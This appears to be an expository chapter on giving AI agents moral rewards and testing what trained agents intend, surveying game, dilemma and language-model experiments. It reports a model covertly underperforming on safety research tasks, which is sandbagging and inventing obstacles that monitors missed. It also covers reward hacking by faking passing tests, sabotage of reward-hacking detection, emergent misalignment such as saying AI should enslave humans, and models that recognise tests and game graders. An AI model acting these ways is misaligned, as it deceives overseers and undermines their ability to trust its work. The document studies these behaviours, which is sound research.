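The agent in Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments used GPT-2, an early language model, to suggest commands, and learned which of them earned points. To give it a conscience, they took a classifier trained on everyday moral judgements and had it score the sentence "I", followed by the command. If the score passed a threshold, they subtracted 10 from the command's learned value, which in effect banned it. This is called policy shaping, because it changes the agent's choice directly. They compared it with reward shaping, which instead deducts 0.5 from the reward after an immoral act. They also tried both methods with the true labels in place of the classifier:

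| Agent | Harm to others per episode (sum of degrees) | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on points only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, reward shaping | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, policy shaping | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| True labels, reward shaping | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| True labels, policy shaping | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with the classifier reduced harm by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its tables.) The agents lost almost no progress, but they had made little to begin with: none averaged even 4% completion across the 25 games. The expert's walkthroughs, which finish the games with few unnecessary immoral acts, still have a harm score of 14.12, so some wrongdoing seems to be necessary to win. The same policy shaping would therefore probably cause a more capable agent to lose more progress.

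The classifier also received only the command, without the scene, so it gave "I take the lamp." the same score whether the lamp belonged to the player or a neighbour. Hendrycks and colleagues note that reward shaping has an advantage here because it applies the penalty after the consequences are visible.

Both methods apply the moral signal during training. Mujtaba and colleagues apply it afterwards, to agents that have already learned to collect points. The agent then chooses action a with probability

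π(a) = (1 − α)P_game(a) + αP_moral(a),

where P_game comes from the trained agent and P_moral favours the actions that a classifier considers least likely to involve a particular wrong, such as killing. The designer sets the strength α between 0 and 1. In the results for ten games, a random player's wrongdoing counts as 100 and points are a percentage of the maximum. For the last three agents, the columns for killing and deception refer to the version steered against that wrong:

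| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Policy shaping during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Shaping after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Shaping after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Steered by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

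Shaping after training prevents more violations than shaping during training, but the agent loses about half its points even at α = 0.5. This is because choosing from the mixture is like tossing a coin at each step to decide whether the trained agent or the classifier moves, and the classifier doesn't distinguish harmless actions that advance the game from those that don't. Shaping during training penalises only the flagged actions, so the agent can still learn which of the others work best. It removes most of the excess violations and lowers the score by only two points.

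False alarms are another problem. The classifier catches 94% of killings, but because killings are rare in the games, its published scores imply that only about one in nine of the actions it flags is a killing.

The later method lets a designer change what the agent avoids without retraining it, but it also lets someone undo an agent's training. When Mujtaba and colleagues took the agents shaped during training and steered them towards wrongdoing with α = 0.8, killing rose from 102 to 163 and deception from 98 to 162. Someone also still has to decide which wrongs are worse, since they found that killing and deception tend to move in opposite directions. This is probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to a killing.

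### Five kinds of moral label

A single scale from good to bad does not show what is wrong with an act. Sagar, in *Patronus*, relabels five of the Jiminy Cricket games using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with an opposite vice. A language model assigned the labels. The agent's value for an action then falls by

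10 × Σ wᵢ(viceᵢ − virtueᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight on each of the five foundations. With equal weights of 0.2, an act of cheating costs 2. The sum still allows trade-offs. A lie that comforts a patient might count as both cheating and care, in which case the two would cancel and the penalty would be zero.

The shaped agent completed 6.29% of the games on average, compared with 6.55% for an unshaped agent and 5.00% for one with the 2021 classifier. It accumulated 0.03 units of vice for each per cent of progress, while the other two accumulated 0.09 and 0.10, respectively. The comparison with the classifier is not quite fair, because the new agent had access to the labels Sagar used to score it, while the classifier had to predict an action's morality from the command.

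The shaped agent also appeared to be seven times as virtuous as the others. Most of this came from one game, *Enchanter*, which stops the player from walking into danger and prints a warning. The language model labelled the warning as an act of care by the player, so an agent could earn virtue by repeatedly trying to walk into quicksand. Without *Enchanter*, virtue was close to zero for every agent.

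Sagar checked 150 of the labels, fully agreed with 71% of them and found 19% entirely wrong. Of the five dimensions, harm made up 63.5% of all the labels, while loyalty and authority made up less than 1% each. Sagar gave some agents weights based on surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The liberal agent, which had the highest weight on care, did the least harm, but the differences were small. The labels allow researchers to give an agent a higher weight on fairness than on loyalty, but these games have few situations that would show whether it acts accordingly.

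### Moral rewards in social dilemmas

In a repeated game between two players, a designer can calculate a moral reward directly from the moves and points. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for the prisoner's dilemma and two similar games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. The agents learn from these rewards:

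| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | its own points |
| Utilitarian | both players' points added together |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the last round, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 minus the difference between the players' points divided by their sum |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

The deontological rule, "do not defect against a cooperator", requires the state to include the opponent's last move. Suppose an agent's reward is its own points minus a penalty of 5 for breaking the rule, and the agent considers only the current round. Defecting gains it 1 point whatever the opponent does now (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Defecting therefore changes its reward by 1 − 5 = −4 if the opponent cooperated last time, and by +1 if the opponent defected. An agent that knows the last move will cooperate if the opponent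 cooperated last time and defect otherwise.

If the state doesn't include the last move, the agent has to make the same choice every time, so it can't follow the rule only where the rule applies. When the opponent cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, defecting changes the agent's reward by 1 − 5q on average. The agent therefore always defects if q is below 0.2 and always cooperates if q is above 0.2. A rule such as "forgive the first betrayal" would need an even longer memory.

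In Tennant and colleagues' experiments, each agent's state includes both players' last moves, and the moral agents learn from the moral reward alone. Each pair played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological and kind agents always ended up cooperating with each other. Against a selfish agent, they kept cooperating while it defected.

This result is strange for the deontological agent, since its norm allows it to defect against a defector. Its reward in that case is 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so it learns the same value for both moves. It always cooperated, presumably because of how the program breaks ties, so the result does not show that following this norm makes an agent easy to exploit.

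The equality reward has a similar gap. Two players who both defect are as equal as two who both cooperate, so both pairs get the full reward of 1. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half of the runs, although Tennant and colleagues found that much longer training slowly led them to cooperate.

The utilitarian, deontological and kind agents behaved alike in all three games, so an observer could not tell which theory each was trained on. Their behavior could differ under other payoffs. For example, if a lone defector got 10 points instead of 4, defecting against a cooperator would raise the players' total from 6 to 11. A utilitarian agent would then have a reason to defect, but a deontological agent would not.

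*Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) presents explicit moral rewards as a middle way between hand-written rules and learning from human feedback. Hand-written rules don't cover situations that nobody foresaw, and learning from human feedback leaves the moral principle unstated, so nobody can inspect it. People can inspect a reward formula, and the agent still learns how to act on it. But they can still overlook what the formula leaves out, as the tie between cooperating and defecting illustrates.

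### From games to language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used deontological and utilitarian rewards to fine-tune (further train) a small language model, Gemma 2, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also showed that such training can make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other matrix games, games defined by a small table of payoffs like the one above.

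This is transfer between similar games. An and Du (2026) object in *MoralReason* that the long training and the similarity of the games make it hard to tell whether the model learned something general. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) provides better evidence. It reports that a language model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The benefit appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Two-player reciprocity games did not produce it, so the two-player dilemma may be a poor way to teach morality. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

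An and Du trained a language model on written moral dilemmas. In one, the model must choose whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who is harmless now but will soon be able to fight again. They used 680 dilemmas on which human judges had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and picked an action from each perspective. For the wounded soldier, the utilitarian answer was to kill him, and the other two were to refuse.

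They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, one for each theory. A copy earned 3 for choosing its theory's action, −1 for the other action and −3 for an unclear answer. It also earned 0.3 for each word in its reasoning that An and Du associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2. Training used 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and testing used 50 others. The test prompt did not name a theory. The scores measure how closely the model's choices matched each theory, relative to the other two:

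| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained as a utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained as a deontologist | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The virtue copy never improved on its starting score of 0.586.

An and Du calculate these scores from the share of choices that matched each theory, using a formula that can exaggerate the differences between match rates, depending on a setting called the temperature. For instance, match rates of 80%, 40% and 40% give the first theory a score of 0.965 at a temperature of 0.1, but only 0.43 at a temperature of 1. The scores for the trained copies are also the best that each reached on the test dilemmas during training, which makes the copies look better than they otherwise would. The deontological copy's score peaked halfway through training and then declined.

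An and Du suggest that training for virtue ethics failed because the model already leaned toward it. This can't be the whole explanation, since a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. Training may also have failed because the labels contained little that was specific to virtue ethics. With two actions and three theories, at least two theories must agree on every dilemma, so the virtue label added information of its own only when both other theories opposed it. The labels also reduce each theory to a list of approved actions. This suits utilitarianism fairly well, but virtue ethics is largely about why a person acts and what they are like, which designs based on lasting traits are at least meant to capture.

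An and Du capped the reward for keywords so that it can't make up for a wrong choice. A wrong choice with all the right words earns −1 + 2 = 1, less than the 3 for a right choice with none of them. But the agent earns the keyword reward whether or not its reasoning influenced the choice. A similar problem arose with the robot that valued quiet, which learned to report "relief".

### The same act with a different stated purpose

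In the original bedside example, no reward based on the states and actions could distinguish the robot that sedates for relief from the one that sedates for quiet. But a language model's training data usually includes the request as well as the act. The request may give a purpose, and experiments since 2025 have found that this can change what the model learns from the same act.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with some code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, for example what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers were malicious, including the view that AI should enslave humans. They called this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task emergent misalignment.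 Two controls help to locate the cause:

| What the user asks for in training | What the assistant supplies | Misaligned answers to eight selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help with code | flawed code | about 20% |
| Flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | the same flawed code | almost none |
| Ordinary help with code | sound code | almost none |

The first two rows have the same outputs, so the flawed code alone can't explain the misalignment, and the request must matter too. However, the second row changes more than the purpose. The user has also asked for the flaw, so the assistant is no longer deceiving anyone. In Anscombe's terms, writing the same lines is "sabotaging a customer's program" under one description and "preparing teaching material" under another.

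A further control suggests that the deception matters. Betley and colleagues trained another model to comply with harmful requests, and it gave far fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on hidden flaws. This second model did what its users asked, although their purposes were bad. An experiment to isolate the effect of purpose would have to keep the user's knowledge and consent fixed and vary only the reason for wanting the flawed code.

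### Permission to cheat

Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning when it studied reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit early with a signal that the tests have passed. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where these tricks could work.

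As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

They repeated the training with different prompt instructions about cheating. In one version, they asked the model to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand their training environments. The model cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment on the other tests was 75–90% lower. A milder instruction, that the task was just to make the grading program accept the answer, also reduced misalignment. When they forbade cheating and the model learned to cheat anyway, misalignment remained high.

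This technique is called inoculation prompting. The reward for cheating was the same with and without permission, so the reward alone does not determine what a model learns about situations outside its training. In an MDP, the prompt is part of the state, and the reward function specifies only how good each action is in each state, not how a neural network generalizes to new states. A description in the prompt can therefore greatly change what the agent learns, even if it doesn't change the reward.

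The technique kept the cheating from spreading to other behaviour, but it did not stop the cheating. If a hospital trained a care robot on cases of sedating people to keep them quiet, and told it that these were permitted exercises, the robot might become less likely to lie or steal, but it would have practised sedating people just as much.

### Purpose or surprise?

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation than the idea that these models learn from the purpose of an act, as a person might. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with a prompt saying that it always speaks Spanish learned to write in capitals, but it still answered in English once the prompt was removed. Speaking Spanish is not a moral matter, and the prompt gave no purpose for it.

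They suggest that an instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push towards the training answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing flawed code when a user asks for ordinary help, and a 95% chance when the user asks for flawed code. Then 1 − p is 0.99 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The smaller push puts less pressure on the model to change in general ways, such as becoming more malicious.

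This explanation also covers Tan and colleagues' finding that a prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant protected it too. A theory about good purposes does not explain that finding, because such a prompt gives the flawed code a bad purpose, though it makes the code just as unsurprising. Prompts seem to protect the model by accounting for the behaviour, and a benign purpose is one of several ways to do that.

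The two explanations are partly compatible. A stated purpose can make flawed code less surprising only if the model has learned how purposes and acts usually go together, so it must represent purpose in some way. But the purpose it represents is the user's, or that of a character the model is playing. None of these experiments applies the causal test for intention to the model or establishes that it has a purpose of its own that explains its choice, as quiet explains robot B's.

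### Work framed as safety research

The stated purpose of a task can also affect how well a trained model does it. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt presented the work as safety research and about 16% when the prompt presented it as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

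The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI's view is that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Instead, the model did worse work without disclosing it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Because the tasks were matched, the gap is evidence that the model responded to the stated purpose of the work. Many designers would like agents to distinguish between purposes. A care robot, for example, should respond differently to "sedate her to ease her pain" and "sedate her so that the ward is quiet". But this is useful only if the response is acceptable. A robot that responded to an objectionable purpose by secretly giving half the dose would be worse than one that refused the order.

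The scores could also have several explanations. The model may have been trying to hinder research it considered wrong, or it may have learned in training that less effort was enough on such tasks. Tests of reward-seeking address the second possibility. In either case, someone could presumably get better work from the model by presenting safety research as capabilities research, just as someone who wants to sabotage a program could claim to be teaching a security class. An agent that acts on stated purposes therefore needs a way to check whether they are true.

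## Testing what a trained agent is after

With an agent's rewards and a causal model, an inspector can calculate what the agent intends. A trained neural network rarely reveals either, but the inspector can still change the agent's surroundings and watch what it does. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the outcomes the agent might be acting to bring about.
2. Find scenes in which these outcomes come apart, so that one can happen without the others.
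3. Guarantee one outcome at a time, in a way the agent can detect.
4. See whether the agent still does the same thing.

For the care robots, the effects to test are relief, quiet and grogginess. The inspector can guarantee quiet by moving the patient who is calling out to a soundproof room. Robot B, which sedates for quiet, then waits, while robot A, which sedates for relief, still sedates. An anaesthetist can guarantee relief by numbing the painful leg of a patient who keeps calling out from fear. In this case A waits and B sedates. If the nurses will wake the patient every hour, she will be groggy in the morning whether or not she is sedated. Both robots still sedate her, so neither was acting for grogginess.

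The result depends on what the list includes. A robot that sedates patients because the nurses praise it for doing so would keep sedating them in all three tests, and the inspector would learn only that the list is incomplete.

### A definition based on behaviour

Ward and colleagues turn this procedure into a definition of behavioural intention. They treat the agent as a rule Γ that gives a policy for every version of the environment, so Γ(M) is what the agent does in environment M. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing it changes the policy:

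Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y guaranteed).

Here Y is a set that contains the outcome, and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would have the same effect. The formula contains no utilities, so an inspector can apply it without knowing what the agent values.

They prove that this definition agrees with their subjective one, which uses the agent's own utilities and beliefs, under two conditions. The agent must choose the best policy in every version of the environment, and it must keep its original policy over an alternative only when the original is strictly better. Guaranteeing outcomes that the original policy would produce anyway doesn't change that policy's score. So if a perfectly rational agent then switches, the alternative must have become at least as good, which is what the subjective definition requires. The second condition covers ties, where an agent that kept its old policy out of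 inertia would have the intention without showing it.

With real agents, the test can miss an intention or find a false one. Suppose robot B has learned to sedate anyone who calls out, and its sensors cannot detect whether a room is soundproof. It continues sedating people in the soundproof room, so the test finds no intention to bring about quiet, even though its training rewarded quiet. Or suppose the inspector guarantees grogginess by giving the patient another drug, and the robot has a rule against combining drugs. The robot stops sedating because of that rule, but the definition implies that it had been acting to make patients groggy.

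### CoinRun and GPT-4

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level, avoiding obstacles, to collect a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported that an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right ignored the coin when they put it somewhere else, and ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues point to the case where the coin is directly in front of the agent, so it is sure to get the coin. The agent still ran to the end, so the coin alone was not its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many different places stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it, so by the definition, this agent intended to get the coin.

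An agent can have several reasons for an action at once, so a complete check would have to guarantee each combination of outcomes in turn. Ten candidate outcomes give 1,023 combinations, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model in 2023. They edited a prompt so that some outcome had already happened, or was sure to, and looked for a change in the meaning of the reply:

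| Original situation | Added to the prompt | Effect on the reply | What the definition implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who fears a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | GPT-4 recommends aspirin; before, it told the user to call for help | It intended the user to get medical help |
| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana" | The user mentions a banana | It stops hinting | It intended the user to say "banana" |
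| The same | The user mentions an apple | It keeps hinting | It did not intend the user to say "apple" |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user already knows how to make C-4 | It refuses; before, it translated them | It intended the user to learn how to make C-4 |

In a further version, GPT-4 learned from its prompt that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user first towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, towards "banana". The definition therefore also covers an outcome that GPT-4 pursued only as a means.

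The conclusion about explosives is hard to believe. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the user named C-4, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle in the road. Or it may have recognised the subject all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user wrote "C-4". In the second case, they allow that GPT-4 may have intended to teach the user. In both cases, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome.

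As a control to separate these effects, the inspector could add "I don't know how to make C-4", which names the explosive without guaranteeing anything. If GPT-4 still refused, the word would explain the refusal. A similar control would be worthwhile in the heart attack case, where the added sentence also makes the user sound calmer and better informed. Ward and colleagues show only one exchange for each version of a prompt, and such models' replies vary, so these cases illustrate the method more than they measure GPT-4's behavior.

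### How close an agent comes to making something happen

After an accident, an investigator may have a record of the events and a copy of the agent's policy, but no list of its goals. For this situation, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a numerical measure. In each state s they calculate three probabilities that an event such as a collision will happen: P_max under the policy most likely to cause it, P_min under the policy most likely to avoid it, and P_π under the agent's own policy π. The scope of agency is how much difference any agent could make:

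σ(s) = P_max − P_min.

The intention quotient is how far the agent went towards the maximum:

ρ(s) = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

For example, suppose the most aggressive driver would hit a pedestrian with probability 0.9, the most careful driver with probability 0.1, and the car under investigation with probability 0.7. The scope of agency σ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the intention quotient ρ is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. For a sequence of states, σ is the average across states and ρ is an average weighted by each state's σ, so moments when no driver could have changed the outcome do not affect ρ.

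When σ is at least 0.5, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In all other cases, they generate similar scenes and average over those as well.

Their case study is a simulated street where a car hits a pedestrian on a crossing. A parked truck blocks the car's view and part of the road is slippery. They exclude policies that stop the car when nobody is within 15 metres, since comparing the car with one that never moves would be unfair. In the original scene the quotient was 0.73, but σ was only 0.18, because hardly any driver could have stopped in time. They then varied the position and slipperiness of the wet patch, the caution of the pedestrian and whether the truck was there. (As printed, their formula counts a collision whenever the car and pedestrian are within 5 metres in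 either direction, along the road or across it. They presumably meant both.)

They compared three drivers. Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, explains how he designed them:

| Driver | Scenes analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian when it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Reckless, takes no account of the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
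| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The measure ranked the drivers correctly. Its result for the reckless driver remained inconclusive, which seems right, since recklessness is neither aiming at a collision nor avoiding one. The thesis suggests treating intermediate quotients as a sign of recklessness or negligence. The sample was small, though, with three hand-built drivers on one street, and the thesis leaves a comparison with human judgements of intention to others.

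The thesis also describes a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. In 30 zones it accelerates to 80. Under the measure, this counts as evidence that it intends to speed, although it is trying to drive at the limit. Cano Córdoba replies that for other road users the fault is equivalent to intentional speeding. This equivalence may be good enough for deciding whether to take the car off the road, but it is a less convincing basis for blaming the car's maker for deliberate harm.

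### The care robots' quotients

In the original scene, the measure gives both care robots an intention quotient of 1 for relief, quiet and grogginess, although neither wants the grogginess. Sedating makes all three outcomes certain and waiting rules them out, so P_max is 1 and P_min is 0 for each. Both robots sedate, so P_π is also 1.

We now add the scene in which a patient sings loudly but is not in pain. A waits and B sedates. There is no pain to relieve, so σ for relief is 0 and the scene does not count towards relief. A scores 1 for quiet in the original scene and 0 in the new one, so its average falls to 0.5, while B's stays at 1. But B also scores 1 for grogginess in both scenes, so the measure still can't distinguish B's aim from its side effect.

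A scene with a silent patient in pain solves this. B waits, giving up a chance to make someone groggy. The ward is quiet whatever the robot does, so this scene does not count towards quiet. The averages become:

| Outcome | A, two scenes | B, two scenes | A, three scenes | B, three scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Quiet | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Grogginess | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

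Each robot now scores 1 only for its own aim. The formula is unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from choosing a scene in which grogginess and quiet no longer occur together. Random variations of the original bedside, such as a different bed or a taller patient, could have left all the scores at 1.

### Raising the cost

Another way to test a motive is to make the behaviour more demanding. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) give the example of a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. An observer could send the date to work elsewhere, or make the shifts longer, and see whether the volunteer keeps coming. They propose that an agent acting for a moral reason should be less deterred as the action becomes more demanding than one acting for other reasons. It should still be deterred by greater demands in morally neutral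 matters, because otherwise it may simply be inflexible.

Mao and colleagues tested this with two agents in a simulated orchard. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat all of it, but cannot tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, cannot reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. They count it as help when the short agent fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks it and drops it, and the short agent eats it. They put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit so that the tall agent loses more eating time by helping, since it cannot eat while it crosses.

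The tall agent's reward in each step is

its own reward − β × max(0, its recent rewards − the short agent's recent rewards),

so a higher β makes it more averse to being ahead. They trained three tall agents on deserts up to 15 cells wide and tested them on deserts up to 20. As the desert widened, the agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β = 0.5. The agent with β = 0.25 stopped helping altogether once helping had a cost.

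Mao and colleagues did not run the test on a morally neutral behaviour, so they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They even doubt that the tall agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent. The reward also makes it unclear what the tall agent is after, because it can reduce its penalty either by feeding the short agent or by eating less itself.

Raising the penalty for sedating would not by itself distinguish the two care robots. If an inspector raises the penalty on the act of sedating from 1 to c, sedating scores 10 − c − 1 for both robots, and both stop sedating when c exceeds 9. A third robot that gains 20 from quiet would continue until c reached 19, so by this test it would look more moral than A. In the volunteer's case, longer shifts therefore measure how strong the motive is, while sending the date elsewhere helps identify what the motive is.

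### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Any model trained with a grader, a program that scores its answers, might learn to seek the grader's approval. Such a model behaves like one that aims to do what its users ask, as long as the grader rewards what users ask for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

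An agent can seek reward without reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because it expects the grader to notice. Like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest out of self-interest, the model behaves as intended but not for the right reason.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tune a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of meetings. For one copy of the model, the documents state that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite. For another copy, they reverse the preferences. Neither style is better, so a model that ignored both authorities would write the same code in either case. The measure compares how often each copy uses the style:

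Δ = logit R(grader for, users against) − logit R(grader against, users for).

R is the share of answers in the style, and logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). The logarithm matters when a rate is near 0 or 100% and has little room to move. A positive Δ means the model's answers agree with the grader.

They gave the authorities opposing preferences because a simpler version of the test had failed. When they taught a model only one authority's preference, it inferred the others' preferences from it. For example, they taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that a fictional EU law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership supported the law, and adopted the style. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three test models had been trained to please.

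They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. This training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones on average. Preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against each other.

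Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had promised a supervisor something that it could keep only by leaving its task unfinished. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with Δ calculated from the rounded percentages:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
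|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, the later checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, against the leadership's wishes. When it kept its promise, this was largely because it believed honesty would be rewarded. The earlier checkpoint broke its promise less often in both conditions than it had before the fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about honesty made the model more honest in general. This is one reason to rely on the difference between the conditions rather than either rate alone.

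The result may not extend to other models. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore probably does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

The method also doesn't establish why a model wants the grader's approval. It may want approval for its own sake, or to avoid being retrained so that it can pursue something else later. Similarly, a test at the bedside may show that a robot pursues relief without showing whether it wants relief as a means to quiet. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both motives for seeking approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that nearby motives are at least about as plausible as wanting reward itself. For instance, a model that wanted its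 developer to deploy it would also have reason to please the grader, so that motive belongs on the inspector's list too.

### Which motives training favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. If developers knew which pressures favour misaligned traits, they could address the cause. One hypothesis, drawn from a toy model in *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

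For example, suppose training consists of a million attempts, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that suits only one kind of task gets at most 10,000 chances to earn reward, while the strategy "work out what the grader wants and do it" can earn reward on all million attempts. With only two kinds of task, each specialised habit would get up to 500,000 chances, so the general strategy would have a much smaller advantage. The toy model behaves similarly. Even if a model rarely reasons about reward at the start, enough variety in training can make this reasoning dominant.

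"Work out what the user wants and do it" is as general a strategy as seeking reward. Variety in training explains why a general strategy beats a collection of habits, but it doesn't explain why seeking reward would beat trying to help. The outcome may depend on where training starts. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* argues that the strategies a model tries early can strongly affect the solution it learns, because the ones that succeed get more practice.

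It also depends on how often the grader is wrong. In CoinRun, varying the levels taught the agent to go for the coin because the coin was no longer always at the end of the level, and the reward stayed with the coin. Adding more tasks cannot make reward-seeking score worse than helpfulness in the same way, unless the model misjudges what the grader rewards. A competent reward-seeker scores as well as a helpful model when the grader rewards what the designer wants, and better when the grader makes a mistake.

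### Scenes nobody tried

An experiment provides evidence only about scenes like those it includes. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs and limit their claims to the tasks they tested. A model may reason about graders when it writes code, where tests usually determine the score, but not in ordinary conversation. Likewise, a care robot might act for relief during the day and for quiet at night if complaints about noise affected its reward only at night. Tests run only during the day would then identify it as robot A.

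An inspector can't test every scene, because 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is night or whether a relative is present, produce about a million scenes. The inspector has to guess which features matter, and the agent's training history is probably the best guide. For the care robot, the inspector would look for training situations in which relief and quiet earned different rewards, and for those in which relief and quiet always occurred together.

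### Models that suspect a test

A more serious problem arises if the agent can recognise the test. Suppose robot B has learned that inspectors use singing patients, and that it loses 20 points if an inspector sees it sedate one. Sedating then scores 8 − 20 = −12, so B waits, as A would. With no inspector nearby, B still sedates patients to get quiet.

Højmark and colleagues found models reasoning in this way. One decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward this. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and followed that of OpenAI's leadership instead. GPT-5.5 took the contrast between the grader's and users' preferences to be a test and submitted the code that users preferred. Counting only the final answers would have recorded these models as siding with users or developers.

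This is one reason Højmark and colleagues put the preferences into training documents rather than the prompt. The model then writes its code without a suspicious instruction in its prompt. Even so, siding with the grader is stronger evidence than siding with users, because a model that wants graders' approval has a reason to hide it.

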